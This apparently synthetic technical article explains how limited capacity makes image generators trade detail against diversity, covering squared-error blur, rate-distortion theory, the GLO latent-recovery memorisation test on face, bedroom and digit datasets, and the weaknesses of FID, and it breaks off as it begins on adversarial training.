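# Memorisation and generalisation in image generators of limited capacity: the trade-off between detail and diversity

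## Why limited capacity forces a choice between detail and diversity

An image generator is a neural network that turns a list of numbers, often random ones, into a picture. It learns from a collection of example images, called the training set, by adjusting its weights, the millions of internal numbers that determine its output. Researchers usually keep back a second collection from the same source, called the test set, which they don't use in training. A generator trained on photographs of faces may produce near-copies of those photographs, new but blurry faces, or new faces as sharp as the originals. The outcome depends a good deal on how much information the network can hold compared with how much the training set contains.

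The numbers that select a particular output are called its latent code. Much of the research relies on reconstruction, which tests how closely a generator can reproduce a target image. Some generators are paired with an encoder, a network that supplies a suitable code. For the others, an experimenter has to search for the code whose output is closest to the target, a process called latent recovery.

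A poor reconstruction usually loses detail, which is the high-frequency part of an image. Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness changes across the image. A clear sky has mostly low frequencies, while hair and fabric have high ones. A Fourier transform splits an image into wave patterns, one for each frequency and direction, and the power of a wave is its strength squared. Diversity is how much of the data's variety the generator's outputs cover.

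*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known ways of training a generator. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random noise into images, alongside a discriminator, which learns to distinguish those images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real, and training never compares its output with any one training image.

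A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an image into a small cloud of possible codes, and the decoder rebuilds the image from a code drawn from that cloud. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps the clouds close to a simple random distribution, so that random codes also decode into plausible pictures.

A diffusion model uses a denoiser, a network trained to estimate clean images from copies with varying amounts of random noise added. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. If the sampler adds no fresh noise along the way, the starting noise acts as the latent code.

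### Weight capacity and code length

Weight capacity and code length can each limit an image generator. Weight capacity is how much information about particular images the network's weights can hold. Code length is the number of bits in the latent code that specifies one output. All the training images share the weights, so each image stored there leaves less room for the others. A code specifies only one image, and its length doesn't depend on the size of the training set.

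The clearest measurement of how much a model's weights can store comes from text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random strings. These contain no pattern to learn, so anything a model retained had to be memory of those particular strings. The amount retained rose with the amount of data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a parameter is one adjustable weight). Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the extra precision added little capacity.

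These figures are for GPT-style language models, and an image generator might store more or less, but they give a rough sense of scale. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set with 50,000 training photographs at 32 by 32 pixels, takes 24,576 bits uncompressed. A model with 6.86 million parameters in the language study stored about 27 million bits. At that rate, an image generator of the same size could store about 1,100 of the 50,000 pictures, or more if it compressed them well.

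When a code consists of discrete symbols, its length in bits is the number of symbols times the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size. *Flow to the Mode* (2025) uses this measure to compare systems that compress images into symbols. *Tokenizer-Generator Coupling in Medical Image Generation* (2026) uses an 8 by 8 grid with one symbol per position. That is 640 bits per image with a vocabulary of 1,024, or 768 bits with a vocabulary of 4,096.

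A code made of real numbers also has limited capacity, though the limit is harder to count. In *Learnings from Scaling Visual Tokenizers for Reconstruction and Generation*, Hansen-Estruch, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained encoder-decoder pairs with codes of between 256 and 65,536 numbers per image. The quantity of numbers in the code predicted reconstruction quality better than the code's shape or the amount of computation did, and numerical precision made almost no difference. Smaller codes lost high-frequency detail first. Below 4,096 numbers, or one for every 48 colour values in a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, textures merged but the overall structure remained.

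A longer code allows more accurate reconstruction, but training may not achieve it. In *Tokenizer-Generator Coupling in Medical Image Generation*, going from 8 to 16 channels in a VAE's code lowered the peak signal-to-noise ratio of its reconstructions from 34.4 to 32.3. This ratio is a logarithmic score, and a higher value means a closer match to the original image.

### Why squared error blurs

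Suppose that a shortage of either kind leaves the generator with one output for several different targets. Most reconstruction losses are squared errors: subtract the output from the target pixel by pixel, square the differences and add them up. For n target images x₁ to xₙ with mean m, the total squared error of an output y is

Σ‖xᵢ − y‖² = Σ‖xᵢ − m‖² + n‖y − m‖².

The first term on the right does not depend on y, and the second is zero only when y equals m. So the best single output is the average of the targets.

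Averaging images can preserve coarse structure while erasing fine detail. For example, two photographs might show the same grey wall with faint stripes that alternate in brightness between 0.3 and 0.7, with the bright stripes in one falling where the dark stripes are in the other. Their average is a uniform 0.5, which shows the wall without its stripes. Its squared error is 0.04 per pixel against each photograph. A perfect copy of the first photograph has an error of 0 against the first and 0.16 against the second, so its average error is 0.08, twice that of the flat image.

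The same effect occurs at each frequency. *Controlling generative models with continuous factors of variations* (2020) considers a code that cannot record the phase of high-frequency waves (where their crests fall). If the true wave has strength A and the output contains a wave of strength a with its crests in effectively random places, the expected squared error is A² + a². This error is smallest when a = 0, so any fine texture in the output makes it worse. Even a generator that could draw convincing hair would have a lower expected error if it drew a smooth patch of the right colour.

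Lai and colleagues attribute the blurriness of VAEs to this averaging. Where the code distributions of two images overlap, the best output is a weighted mean of both images. The optimal denoiser in a diffusion model also returns an average, taken over the images that could lie behind the noise. Such an average may not resemble any real image. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017), Blau and Michaeli added noise to pictures built from MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and computed the estimate of each original with the least squared error. The originals were pure black and white, but the estimates were blurry.

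Blur results from the loss as well as from limited capacity. Under a loss that penalises blur, a generator with the same capacity could produce one sharp image from the group and none of the others, keeping detail but losing diversity.

Network design can also remove detail, even when capacity is ample. In *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021) trained generators of about equal size to reconstruct just ten images, each paired with its own random code. They varied only the operation that enlarges the picture inside the network. On faces from the CelebA collection, smooth (bilinear) interpolation reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 34.9, compared with 42.4 for a version that inserted zeros between pixels and let later layers fill them in. Since ten small images need little of a network's capacity, missing detail alone does not prove that a generator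 has too little capacity.

### Dividing a fixed number of bits

Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression, puts numbers on the trade. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, work out the best possible use of a limited number of bits when the data consist of independent Gaussian components and squared error is the measure. Each component receives

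bits = max(0, ½ log₂(variance / D)).

D is the same for all components and falls as more bits become available. A component with variance above D gets enough bits to bring its error down to D. A component with variance at or below D gets no bits, so the decoder can do no better than fill in the average, and the error equals the component's variance.

Imagine images with three frequency bands, a coarse one with variance 16, a middle one with variance 4 and a fine one with variance 1. With 3 bits per image, D settles at 1. The coarse band takes 2 bits, the middle band takes 1 and the fine band gets nothing, and the total error is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. With a single bit, D rises to 4. The coarse band takes the whole bit, and the error is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. Now give a network 3,000 bits to spend on remembering images:

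| Bits per image | Coarse / middle / fine | Total error per image | Images covered by 3,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 / 2 / 1 | 0.75 | 500 |
| 3 | 2 / 1 / 0 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 9 | 3,000 |
| 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 21 | any number |

The network can store 1,000 images with an error of 3 or 3,000 images with an error of 9. If the training set has 3,000 images, the network could also store 1,000 of them well and return the average image, with an error of 21, for the other 2,000. The mean error would then be (3 + 21 + 21) / 3 = 15, so storing all 3,000 coarsely gives a lower mean squared error. Someone looking at the pictures might well prefer the 1,000 good ones, and Cover and Thomas report the complaint that squared error is a poor guide to what people notice in images and speech.

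The formula describes an ideal limit, which can be reached only by coding a great many images jointly. Encoding Gaussian numbers one at a time, with one bit each, leaves 36% of the variance as error, compared with 25% at the limit. A network trained by gradual adjustment is not guaranteed to come near either figure.

The example depends on power falling as frequency rises, and real images have this property. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) gives the usual rule that power is proportional to frequency raised to an exponent between −2 and −3, so doubling the frequency divides the power by four to eight. In the toy example, power falls by a factor of four from each band to the next. The toy example leaves out that a real image has many more fine waves than coarse ones, about four times as many with each doubling of frequency, so recording fine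 detail means storing a large number of weak components. Because power is concentrated at low frequencies, they dominate the reconstruction loss in training, as *Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders* (2023) points out. The Gaussian assumption is less safe, because a power-law spectrum does not make a whole image Gaussian, as *How Many Directions Must a Truncated Diffusion Sampler Retain?* (2026) warns. At an edge, for instance, waves of many frequencies line up, and a good compressor can exploit that.

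### What all images share

So far the choice has been between storing a few images in detail and storing many without it. A generator can also store statistics that the images share. The example assumed that the decoder already knew two of these, the average image and the variance of each band, and didn't count the bits needed to store them. The 3,000 bits encoded only how individual images differ from the average.

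A network needs to store shared structure only once. Faces have two eyes above a nose, and textures of skin and hair recur from person to person. Once a network has learned these regularities, it can reuse them for every additional face, so the capacity they take up per image shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. Morris and colleagues make the same distinction for language models, between information about a specific dataset and information about the process that generated the data. On real text, their models memorised until their capacity was full. After that, memory of individual samples declined as the models learned reusable patterns. Reusable patterns save capacity in image generators too, but experiments are needed to establish whether these models make the same switch.

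Shared structure can supply some detail. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues found that a larger decoder improved reconstruction, and they suspect that the decoder partly acts as a generator, filling in local texture from limited information. This texture is right for hair in general, but reproducing the exact position of each strand in one photograph requires information specific to that photograph.

The information needed to reconstruct a training image can come from the latent code or the network's weights, but for any other image it can come only from the code. In the extreme case, a network has stored all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and 16 bits of code are enough to specify which one to return. Sixteen bits could describe very little of a photograph outside the training set.

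To detect memorisation, researchers measure the train-test gap, the difference between reconstruction error on training images and on unseen images from the same source. General knowledge of faces in the weights helps both groups equally, and the codes are the same length for both. If the training images are still reconstructed more accurately on average, the weights must hold information specific to them, which is memorisation.

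Testing for memorisation requires a comparison with unseen images. Morris and colleagues point out that people can prompt a language model to produce almost any string, so producing a given text does not show that the model memorised it. Similarly, an image generator with a long enough code may reproduce a training photograph closely and do just as well on one outside its training set.

The size of the error also matters when the gap is near zero. A generator that returned the same grey square for every target would have almost no gap, and so would one with a code long enough to specify any picture pixel by pixel.

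### Novelty, fidelity and FID

Reconstruction tests what a generator can produce when someone looks for the right code, but not what it produces from random codes. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, use the terms novelty and fidelity for this second question. Novelty means that the outputs are not copies of training images, and fidelity means that they are of good quality and fit the true distribution of the data. Generalisation requires both. A generator of pure static has perfect novelty but no fidelity, and one that replays its training set has fidelity but no novelty.

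The standard score for fidelity is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. It passes a set of generated images and a set of real ones through Inception, a network built to classify photographs, and records the network's internal features for each image. It then summarises each set by the mean μ and covariance matrix C of those features and computes

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½),

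where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is closer. Both blurred pictures and a narrow range of pictures shift these statistics, so FID mixes detail and diversity in a single number. It can also miss very fine detail in large pictures, because, as Hansen-Estruch and colleagues note, the Inception network first resizes every image to 299 pixels.

FID barely detects copying. Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, trained diffusion models on increasingly large subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. While the models were still copying, FID improved as the training set grew, since a larger set of copies covers more of the distribution. When the training set was just large enough for copying to stop, the models produced new but blurred images, and FID got worse. With still more data,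 the images became realistic and FID improved again.

Comparing a model's FID against the training set with its FID against the test set does not help detect copying. Marion and Wu computed both throughout training on CIFAR-10 and saw little or no difference between them, even as their model went from generating new images to generating copies. The two sets come from the same source and have nearly the same statistics, so generated images with statistics close to those of one set are also close to the other. The denoising loss on test images did reveal the change, because it measures the network's error on individual images.

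Researchers measure copying in the samples themselves by the memorised fraction, the share of generated images that are near-copies under a stated threshold. Pai and colleagues count an image as memorised if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Marion and Wu count it if its similarity to some training image, according to a network designed to detect copies, exceeds 0.6. The two rules can give different results for the same image. If the training set contains an image twice, a perfect copy of it is equally close to both, so only the second rule counts it as memorised.

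## Generators trained only to reconstruct, tested on seen and unseen faces

The train-test gap is easiest to interpret in a generator that learns only by reconstruction. Bojanowski, Joulin and colleagues (2017) built one in *Optimizing the Latent Space of Generative Networks* to find out whether GANs succeed because of adversarial training or because of the kind of network that generates the images. That network is usually convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filters at every position in the image. Bojanowski and colleagues kept the generator of DCGAN, an early and widely used GAN, removed the discriminator, and called the method Generative Latent Optimization (GLO).

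### How GLO learns

GLO gives each training image xᵢ its own code zᵢ, which starts out random. Training adjusts the generator's weights θ and the codes together to solve

min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ [ min over zᵢ of ℓ(g(zᵢ), xᵢ) ],

where N is the number of training images, g is the generator with weights θ, and ℓ is a reconstruction loss. At each step the generator turns an image's code into a picture, and the loss compares that picture with the image. The training procedure then shifts both the weights and the code slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It also shrinks any code longer than 1 back to length 1. GLO needs no encoder, because each code can move freely to whatever values reconstruct its image best. To make new images, Bojanowski and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the finished codes and drew fresh codes from it.

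Each code had 32 numbers for MNIST digits and 256 for faces and bedrooms. Squared error alone gave blurry averages of natural photographs, so the generators for every dataset except MNIST were also trained with a second loss that puts more weight on fine detail.

They also held back one image in every 32 for testing. On CelebA faces, the peak signal-to-noise ratio was 27.7 for both training and test images at 64 by 64 pixels, and 26.4 for both at 128 by 128. They tried four datasets, two of them at two sizes, and the training images never scored higher than the test images. By this measure, GLO had not memorised the training images, at least on average. But CelebA has about 200,000 photographs, and these results don't show what the same kind of generator does when it has only a few images to store.

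### The latent recovery test

Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, trained GLO with plain squared error on sets of very different sizes. Their one change to the method was to draw the latent codes at random before training and keep them fixed. They saw no harm to reconstruction or to the quality of new images.

Fixing the codes matters for capacity because fixed random codes contain no information about their faces, so training can link each code to the right picture only by changing the weights. In the original GLO, training can also move the codes of similar faces closer together, so a code comes to contain some information about its image.

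Their test for memorisation has five steps.

1. Split the images into a training set D and a validation set T, and train the generator G on D only.
2. For each target image y in either set, search for the code whose output is nearest to it: z*(y) = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − y‖². The search starts from a random code and leaves the weights alone. It works out how the error would change with each number in the code, adjusts the code accordingly, and repeats. With an optimiser known as L-BFGS this took about 50 rounds, roughly a tenth of what ordinary gradient descent needed.
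3. Take the median recovery error (MRE) of each set: MRE(Y) = median over y in Y of min over z of ‖y − G(z)‖².
4. Compute the normalised gap: (MRE(T) − MRE(D)) / MRE(T). It is 0 when the two medians agree, and it approaches 1 when the training error is tiny by comparison.
5. Apply the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to the two full sets of errors. For every error level e, find the share of training images and the share of validation images with errors below e. The test statistic is the largest difference between these shares. The p-value is the probability that two samples from one distribution would differ by more than that.

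Webster and colleagues count a gap above 10%, or a p-value below 1%, as a sign of memorisation. The two measures can disagree, because with enough images even a small but consistent difference gives a tiny p-value. The p-value also falls when the validation images are easier to reconstruct than the training images. Neither measure is much use for finding a few memorised images, since a generator that stored one training image in a hundred would hardly change the median error.

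For training images, the search may find a better code than the one assigned before training. The test therefore measures the closest image the generator can produce, which may not be the one it produces from the assigned code.

### From 128 faces to 26,000

The main experiment used CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 higher-quality face photographs made from CelebA. Webster and colleagues trained on up to 26,000 of them and got these results for GLO:

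| Training images | Median error, training | Median error, validation | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.00099 | 0.0330 | 97% | 0 to the precision shown |
| 1,024 | 0.00195 | 0.00808 | 76% | 0 to the precision shown |
| 8,192 | 0.00300 | 0.00364 | 17.5% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 26,000 | 0.00427 | 0.00444 | 3.7% | 0.21 |

When the generator is trained on 128 faces, its error on a typical unseen face is 33 times its error on a typical training face, and the two error distributions do not overlap. With 26,000 training faces, the error on training faces is four times as high as it was with 128, the error on unseen faces is about a seventh of what it was, and neither threshold detects memorisation.

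The generators seem to shift from storing individual faces to learning structure shared by all faces, which reproduces each one less exactly. The best evidence is the low validation error of 0.00444, because the generators cannot have stored faces they never saw. The error on training faces is only 0.00017 lower, so anything the weights still hold about individual training faces makes almost no difference to how well a typical one is reconstructed.

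The size of the rise in training error is also consistent with the code supplying most of the information at 26,000 images. Going from 128 to 26,000 images divides the weight capacity available per image by about 200, so reconstructions that depended on that capacity alone should have deteriorated badly. Instead, the error rose fourfold, which the rate-distortion formula equates with a modest loss of about one bit for each component that still gets bits.

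The storage account fits the results less well for the largest training sets. Validation error was lowest at 8,192 images. Between 8,192 and 26,000 images, it rose by 22% and training error rose by 42%. If additional faces simply taught the generator more about faces in general, error on unseen faces should have kept falling. Perhaps a network of this size cannot fit 26,000 arbitrary pairs of codes and faces without getting worse at all of them. It might also need longer training to fit the larger set. Varying the network's size or training time on the same images could separate these explanations, but Webster and colleagues varied the number of images.

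They were surprised that memorisation nearly stopped at only 8,192 images, because the training objective explicitly requires a fixed output for each code. Still, the 17.5% gap at that size is well above their threshold. The 3.7% gap at 26,000 images is also in the direction of memorisation, but it is too small to distinguish from chance with this many images.

### Whether the added error is lost detail

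The median recovery error combines errors of every kind into one number, so the extra training error is not necessarily blur, the usual result of squared error. A reconstruction with the head at a slightly wrong angle or the background too dark can have the same error as a smooth face with smeared hair.

In the version of their paper presented at CVPR, a computer vision conference, Webster and colleagues describe GLO's recovered training images as near copies and its recovered validation images as blurry. That generator had only 256 training faces, too few to learn from, and the blur was in faces it hadn't seen. The example therefore doesn't establish what was missing from the recovered training images when GLO had 26,000 training faces.

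The ten-image experiment by Schwarz and colleagues, which also used fixed random codes and squared error, provides the closest evidence on how learning varies with frequency. On CelebA faces, their generators tended to learn low frequencies before high ones. To test whether high frequencies are inherently harder to learn, Schwarz and colleagues made artificial images with power concentrated in two equally strong bands, at about one tenth and eight tenths of the maximum frequency. A generator that enlarged its picture by inserting zeros between pixels learned both bands at about the same speed, but one that used bilinear interpolation reproduced the high band poorly throughout training. Every version did poorly between the bands, where the images had little power.

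Generators trained with squared error reproduce weak frequencies poorly, and in photographs the weak frequencies are the high ones. *Spatial Frequency Bias in Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) attributes this mainly to the gradient of the squared loss, which vanishes as the error approaches zero. A weak wave starts with a small error, so training does little to correct it. Schwarz and colleagues added a loss on the logarithm of the power spectrum, which penalises errors in weak frequencies more heavily. This removed the false high-frequency patterns left by zero insertion. The network could therefore reproduce those frequencies correctly, but squared error had provided little gradient for learning them.

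DCGAN's generator enlarges its pictures by an operation equivalent to inserting zeros and then filtering. Webster's GLO uses that generator, so interpolation is unlikely to have smoothed away its detail, and what it lost probably depended on how strong each frequency was. High frequencies therefore probably make up a good part of the added error, but this is an inference. Ten images are far too few to use up a network's capacity, and the order in which a network learns frequencies may differ from the order in which it loses them when capacity runs short. Taking the Fourier transform of the difference between each face and its reconstruction, at each of the four training-set sizes, would show how much of the added error is in high frequencies.

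### Adding an encoder or an adversarial loss

GLO is unusual in having no encoder. Webster and colleagues also tested a model they call AEGAN, an encoder and generator trained on squared reconstruction error plus an adversarial loss. The CVPR version added a plain autoencoder, trained on reconstruction alone. For both models, they used the encoder's code instead of searching for one.

| Training faces | Autoencoder: training / validation error | Gap | AEGAN: training / validation error | Gap |
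|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.00336 / 0.106 | 97% | 0.0154 / 0.157 | 90% |
| 1,024 | 0.00419 / 0.0645 | 94% | 0.0852 / 0.116 | 27% |
| 8,192 | 0.00804 / 0.0334 | 76% | 0.0742 / 0.0884 | 16% |
| 26,000 | not reported | not reported | 0.0996 / 0.101 | 1.9% |

As with GLO, the gap between training and validation error shrinks as the training set grows. But here the gap depends on the encoder as well as the generator. An encoder that has adapted to its training faces may produce poor codes for new ones, which raises the validation error even if the generator could have drawn the new faces well. Attributing the gap to the generator alone would require a search over codes.

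The adversarial loss reduced the gap but made reconstruction less accurate. With 8,192 faces, AEGAN's gap is 16% and the plain autoencoder's is 76%, but AEGAN's validation error is more than twice as high and its training error is nine times as high. Its gap is smaller because it reconstructs the faces it has seen so much less accurately, so the smaller gap does not show better generalisation.

CycleGAN, the third type of model with a reconstruction loss, translates between two collections of pictures, such as photographs of Yosemite in summer and in winter. One network translates a picture into the style of the other collection, a second network translates it back, and part of the loss penalises any difference between the original and the result. Webster and colleagues measured this round-trip error. For translation between men's and women's faces, the gap was 47% with 256 training images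 and 26% with 4,096. For the Yosemite pictures, it was 37% with 256 images and 38% with 512.

In CycleGAN, the intermediate picture serves as the latent code and has as many pixels as the original, so a long code does not prevent a gap between seen and unseen faces. CycleGAN also did not seem to run out of capacity as the training set grew. Its training error fell from 0.0090 to 0.0064 between 256 and 4,096 faces, whereas GLO's rose with every increase in data. More data seems to have helped CycleGAN on both seen and unseen faces.

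### Bedrooms and digits

GLO behaved much the same on bedrooms from LSUN, a large collection of scene photographs, as it did on faces. With 8,192 training images, its median error was 0.00545 on training images and 0.00656 on validation images, a gap of 17%. With 32,768 training images, the errors were 0.00658 and 0.00625. The slightly lower error on unseen bedrooms could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

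On MNIST, the gap between training and validation error closed because the generator got worse at reconstructing digits it had seen. As the training set grew from 1,024 to 16,384 digits, the training error tripled, from 0.00029 to 0.00087, while the validation error barely moved, from 0.00089 to 0.00088. The gap fell from 68% to under 1%. On CelebA-HQ, by contrast, about nine tenths of the narrowing between 128 and 26,000 images came from better reconstruction of unseen faces. Judged by squared error, a thousand digits were apparently enough to learn what digits have in common, whereas a generator trained on a thousand faces still had a good deal to learn.

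Bojanowski and colleagues had already found bedrooms hard for GLO. Their model's new images had the general shape of a bedroom but little detail. They suspected a lack of capacity, because a generator trained to reconstruct has to cover every image in the set. In their measurements at 128 by 128 pixels, GLO's peak signal-to-noise ratio dropped from 26.4 on faces to 22.0 on bedrooms. Bedrooms vary more than aligned faces do, so any method with a code of 256 numbers would probably do somewhat worse on them. But principal component analysis, which reconstructs an image as a weighted sum of fixed pictures, dropped only from 23.6 to 21.9 with a code of the same length. GLO's advantage over it shrank from 2.8 points on faces to 0.1 on bedrooms. This partly supports the capacity explanation, but training a larger generator on the same bedrooms would have tested it directly.

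### Two faults in the published table

Anyone using Webster and colleagues' table should know that it contains two faults, which appear in both the preprint and the CVPR version.

The row for GLO trained on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images has the same values in all five columns as the MNIST row for that training-set size, which would not happen with two unrelated datasets. If the values were correct, GLO's training error on CIFAR-10 would also have fallen by two thirds when the training set grew sixteenfold, while it rose on faces, bedrooms and digits. The true result for 16,384 CIFAR-10 images is unknown. The row for 1,024 images looks sound, with errors of 0.00277 and 0.00667 and a gap of 58%.

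The table also omits the minus sign from some gaps. For GLO on 32,768 bedrooms, it lists a gap of 5.4%, but the errors beside it give about −5%. For DCGAN on MNIST, it lists 8.9%, but the errors give about −9%. DCGAN's validation digits were therefore easier to reconstruct than its training digits, although the printed gap makes it seem to fall just short of the 10% threshold for memorisation. The missing signs don't change any verdict in the table, but a reader could easily mistake a chance difference for the beginnings of memorisation.

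### Reading the error and the gap together

The table below combines the training error and the gap because, as AEGAN shows, neither is enough by itself. "Low" and "high" are relative to other models on the same faces.

| Training error | Gap | Example | Likely explanation | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Large | GLO, 128 faces (0.00099 and 0.0330) | The weights store the training images | The validation images are harder for some other reason |
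| Low | Small | GLO, 26,000 faces (0.00427 and 0.00444) | Shared structure and the code are enough to describe any face | The validation set contains near-copies of training images |
| High | Large | AEGAN, 1,024 faces (0.0852 and 0.116) | The weights hold partial information about the training images | The encoder works badly on new images |
| High | Small | AEGAN, 26,000 faces (0.0996 and 0.101) | The generator covers all faces roughly, or only some kinds of face | The search or the encoder fails on every image |

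Pure GANs, which have no reconstruction loss, are in the bottom row. Webster and colleagues found that these models had relatively high errors on faces, with no detectable gap between seen and unseen ones.

A low error with a small gap between seen and unseen faces is the best result, but the CVPR version notes that a generator with a code for every possible picture would also achieve it. Low error is evidence that a generator has learned about faces in particular only if it reconstructs other images less well.

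### Checking the search and the targets

Webster and colleagues tested this by warping the target images smoothly, covering patches with noise or adding noise to every pixel, then searching for codes as before. A generator that draws only realistic faces should reproduce such targets poorly, and the pure GANs had higher errors even for slight distortions. GLO's errors depended on the size of its training set. With 128 faces, a small distortion gave an error of 0.0093, nine times the error on training images. With 26,000 faces it gave 0.00443, against 0.00427 for training images and 0.00444 for validation images. The GLO model trained on 26,000 faces reproduces a slightly damaged face about as well as a real one, so its low error on unseen faces partly reflects flexibility.

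The search can also fail. It starts from a random code and adjusts it step by step to reduce the error, and it may stop at a code that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. To check for this, the experimenter gives the search a picture that the generator made. A code that reproduces it exactly must exist, so any remaining error comes from the search.

For GLO with 26,000 faces, this error was 0.00041, a tenth of the error on real training faces, so the search was good enough. With 1,024 faces it was 0.0013, two thirds of the 0.00195 measured on training images, which means the true training error could be noticeably lower than the value in the table. The check went worse on MNIST, where GLO trained on 16,384 digits had a higher error on its own pictures (0.0014) than on real digits (0.0009). Small differences in the MNIST results are therefore weak evidence.

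Some generators failed the check altogether. Webster and colleagues describe one GAN trained on LSUN bedrooms for which the search did not recover a single generated image. They excluded such networks from the analysis because, they said, the search was not finding the nearest image. Yet their table includes a DCGAN trained on bedrooms with an error of 0.0703 on its own images, almost the same as on training images (0.0706) and validation images (0.0710). Because the search did equally badly on images the generator can certainly produce, the near-zero gap between training and validation errors is not evidence for or against memorisation.

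Failed searches can often be fixed by starting again from different random codes and keeping the best result. For a GAN built from residual blocks (layers with shortcut connections around them), a single search reached an acceptable error on 68% of training images and 67% of test images. Ten restarts raised these figures to 98% and 99%. Failures were about equally common in both sets, so they probably had not created or hidden a gap between them. A few images still seem hard from any starting point. If each start had an independent 68% chance of success, all ten would fail for about one training image in 90,000, but they failed for about one in 50.

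The choice of validation images needs just as much care. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, recommend a random split of a single pool of images. If a model has not memorised anything, the labels "training" and "held-out" are then interchangeable. An experimenter can shuffle the labels B times, recompute the chosen statistic after each shuffle, and obtain an exact p-value:

p = (1 + number of shuffles that give a value at least as large) / (1 + B).

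Majhi and Bagchi apply this shuffling to generated samples, but it would also work for a gap in recovery errors. Webster and colleagues instead trained on the first 26,000 faces in the collection. This is harmless unless the order of the files is related to their content, in which case the validation faces could be harder or easier to recover for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

Even a random split can hide some of the memorisation when the collection contains near-duplicates, such as two shots from the same photo session. If one shot is in the training set and the other is in the validation set, a generator that has stored the first will also reconstruct the second quite well, which lowers the validation error. Removing near-duplicates before splitting avoids the problem. So does randomly assigning each group of similar pictures to one set, provided the significance test also shuffles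 whole groups.

### Why nearest neighbours are a weaker test

Researchers who present a new generator often show a few of its images beside the most similar training images, to demonstrate that it isn't copying. Latent recovery instead starts with a real image and tests how closely the generator can reproduce it, which has several advantages.

Comparing images by pixel similarity can miss memorisation. When Webster and colleagues flipped face photographs left to right, the nearest training image was no longer the original, so a generator that produced mirror images of its training set could pass the test. The usual comparison also covers only the images the generator happens to produce, so it may miss a stored photograph that random codes seldom produce. Latent recovery can check any training image the experimenter chooses.

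The main problem with showing the nearest training image is that there is no baseline for how similar it should be to the generated one. Any decent face generator will produce faces that resemble some training image. Majhi and Bagchi give a numerical example in which a model that has never seen the training points draws from a tighter cluster than the real data. An established test for copying, which compares how close generated and held-out points lie to the training set, gives a strongly positive result. This happens because the model's points are closer to the centre of the data, and so closer to real points in general, whether or not those are in the training set.

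Comparing outputs with held-out images as well as training images helps detect copying, but does not fully solve the problem. Majhi and Bagchi examined 29 generators of CIFAR-10-style pictures and recorded how often the real image nearest to a generated one came from the training set rather than the held-out set. The preference for training images was statistically significant for 7 of the 24 generators that copied essentially nothing. A count restricted to very close matches was significant for none of the 24, and it detected all four generators that copied heavily. They set aside one borderline model. The seven generators depended on their particular training images, but not closely enough to reproduce them. The gap in latent recovery has the same limitation. GLO trained on 8,192 faces has a gap of 17.5%, so it clearly reconstructs its training images better than unseen ones, but that alone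 does not show that its outputs are copies.

Latent recovery requires access to the generator's weights, and the search may find a code that random sampling would almost never draw. It can therefore show that a generator can produce an image, but not how often it would do so.

### Why FID missed GLO's memorisation

Webster and colleagues also computed GLO's FID against the training faces and against the validation faces. The two scores were close even for models whose recovery errors differed greatly between the sets.

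One reason is probably that FID uses images made from random codes. In a space with many dimensions, a new random code lies far from all the codes used in training, so the images that GLO has memorised may not appear in the sample. Latent recovery finds them because it searches for the codes that produce them.

FID would have been poor at detecting copied training images even if there had been any. Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, scored a generator that just returns images from its training set. Its FID was 0.51 against the training set and 5.63 against the test set, while a GAN that produced new images scored 38.6 on both. The copier's FID was higher (worse) on the test set than on the training set, but still far better than the GAN's. In medical imaging, *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage*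 (2026) reports that FID steadily improves as more duplicates of training scans are added to the evaluated set.

Very different sets of pictures can also share the feature statistics that FID compares. *What FID Hides* (2026) optimised 512 images of visual noise to match the feature statistics of real photographs. Their FID was 24.7, better than that of a second set of real photographs.

Gulrajani and colleagues trace the problem to sample size. Suppose a score is reliable with only m generated images. A model that has memorised m² images can produce m of them with few repeats, and the score cannot reliably distinguish these from m new images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which makes m about 224. Any score that stabilises with so few samples can barely detect a model that has memorised the whole set.

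One proposed score, which needs millions of samples, measures how well a newly trained network can tell generated images from real test images. Lower is better, and a memorised training set scores 14.7 while the GAN scores 12.9, so the model that generalises ranks higher. Webster and colleagues object that this method requires a very large test set and a new network for each generator, and that it may favour GANs whose discriminators resemble that network. Latent recovery needs a few thousand validation images and no further training.

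## Adversarial generators: sharp images, no reconstruction gap, missing content

GLO has to reproduce every training image from some code, so a shortage of capacity tends to make all its reconstructions less accurate. GAN training has no such requirement, so a GAN can produce sharp images that cover only part of the data.

### What the adversarial loss rewards

Training a GAN in its original form means solving

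min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

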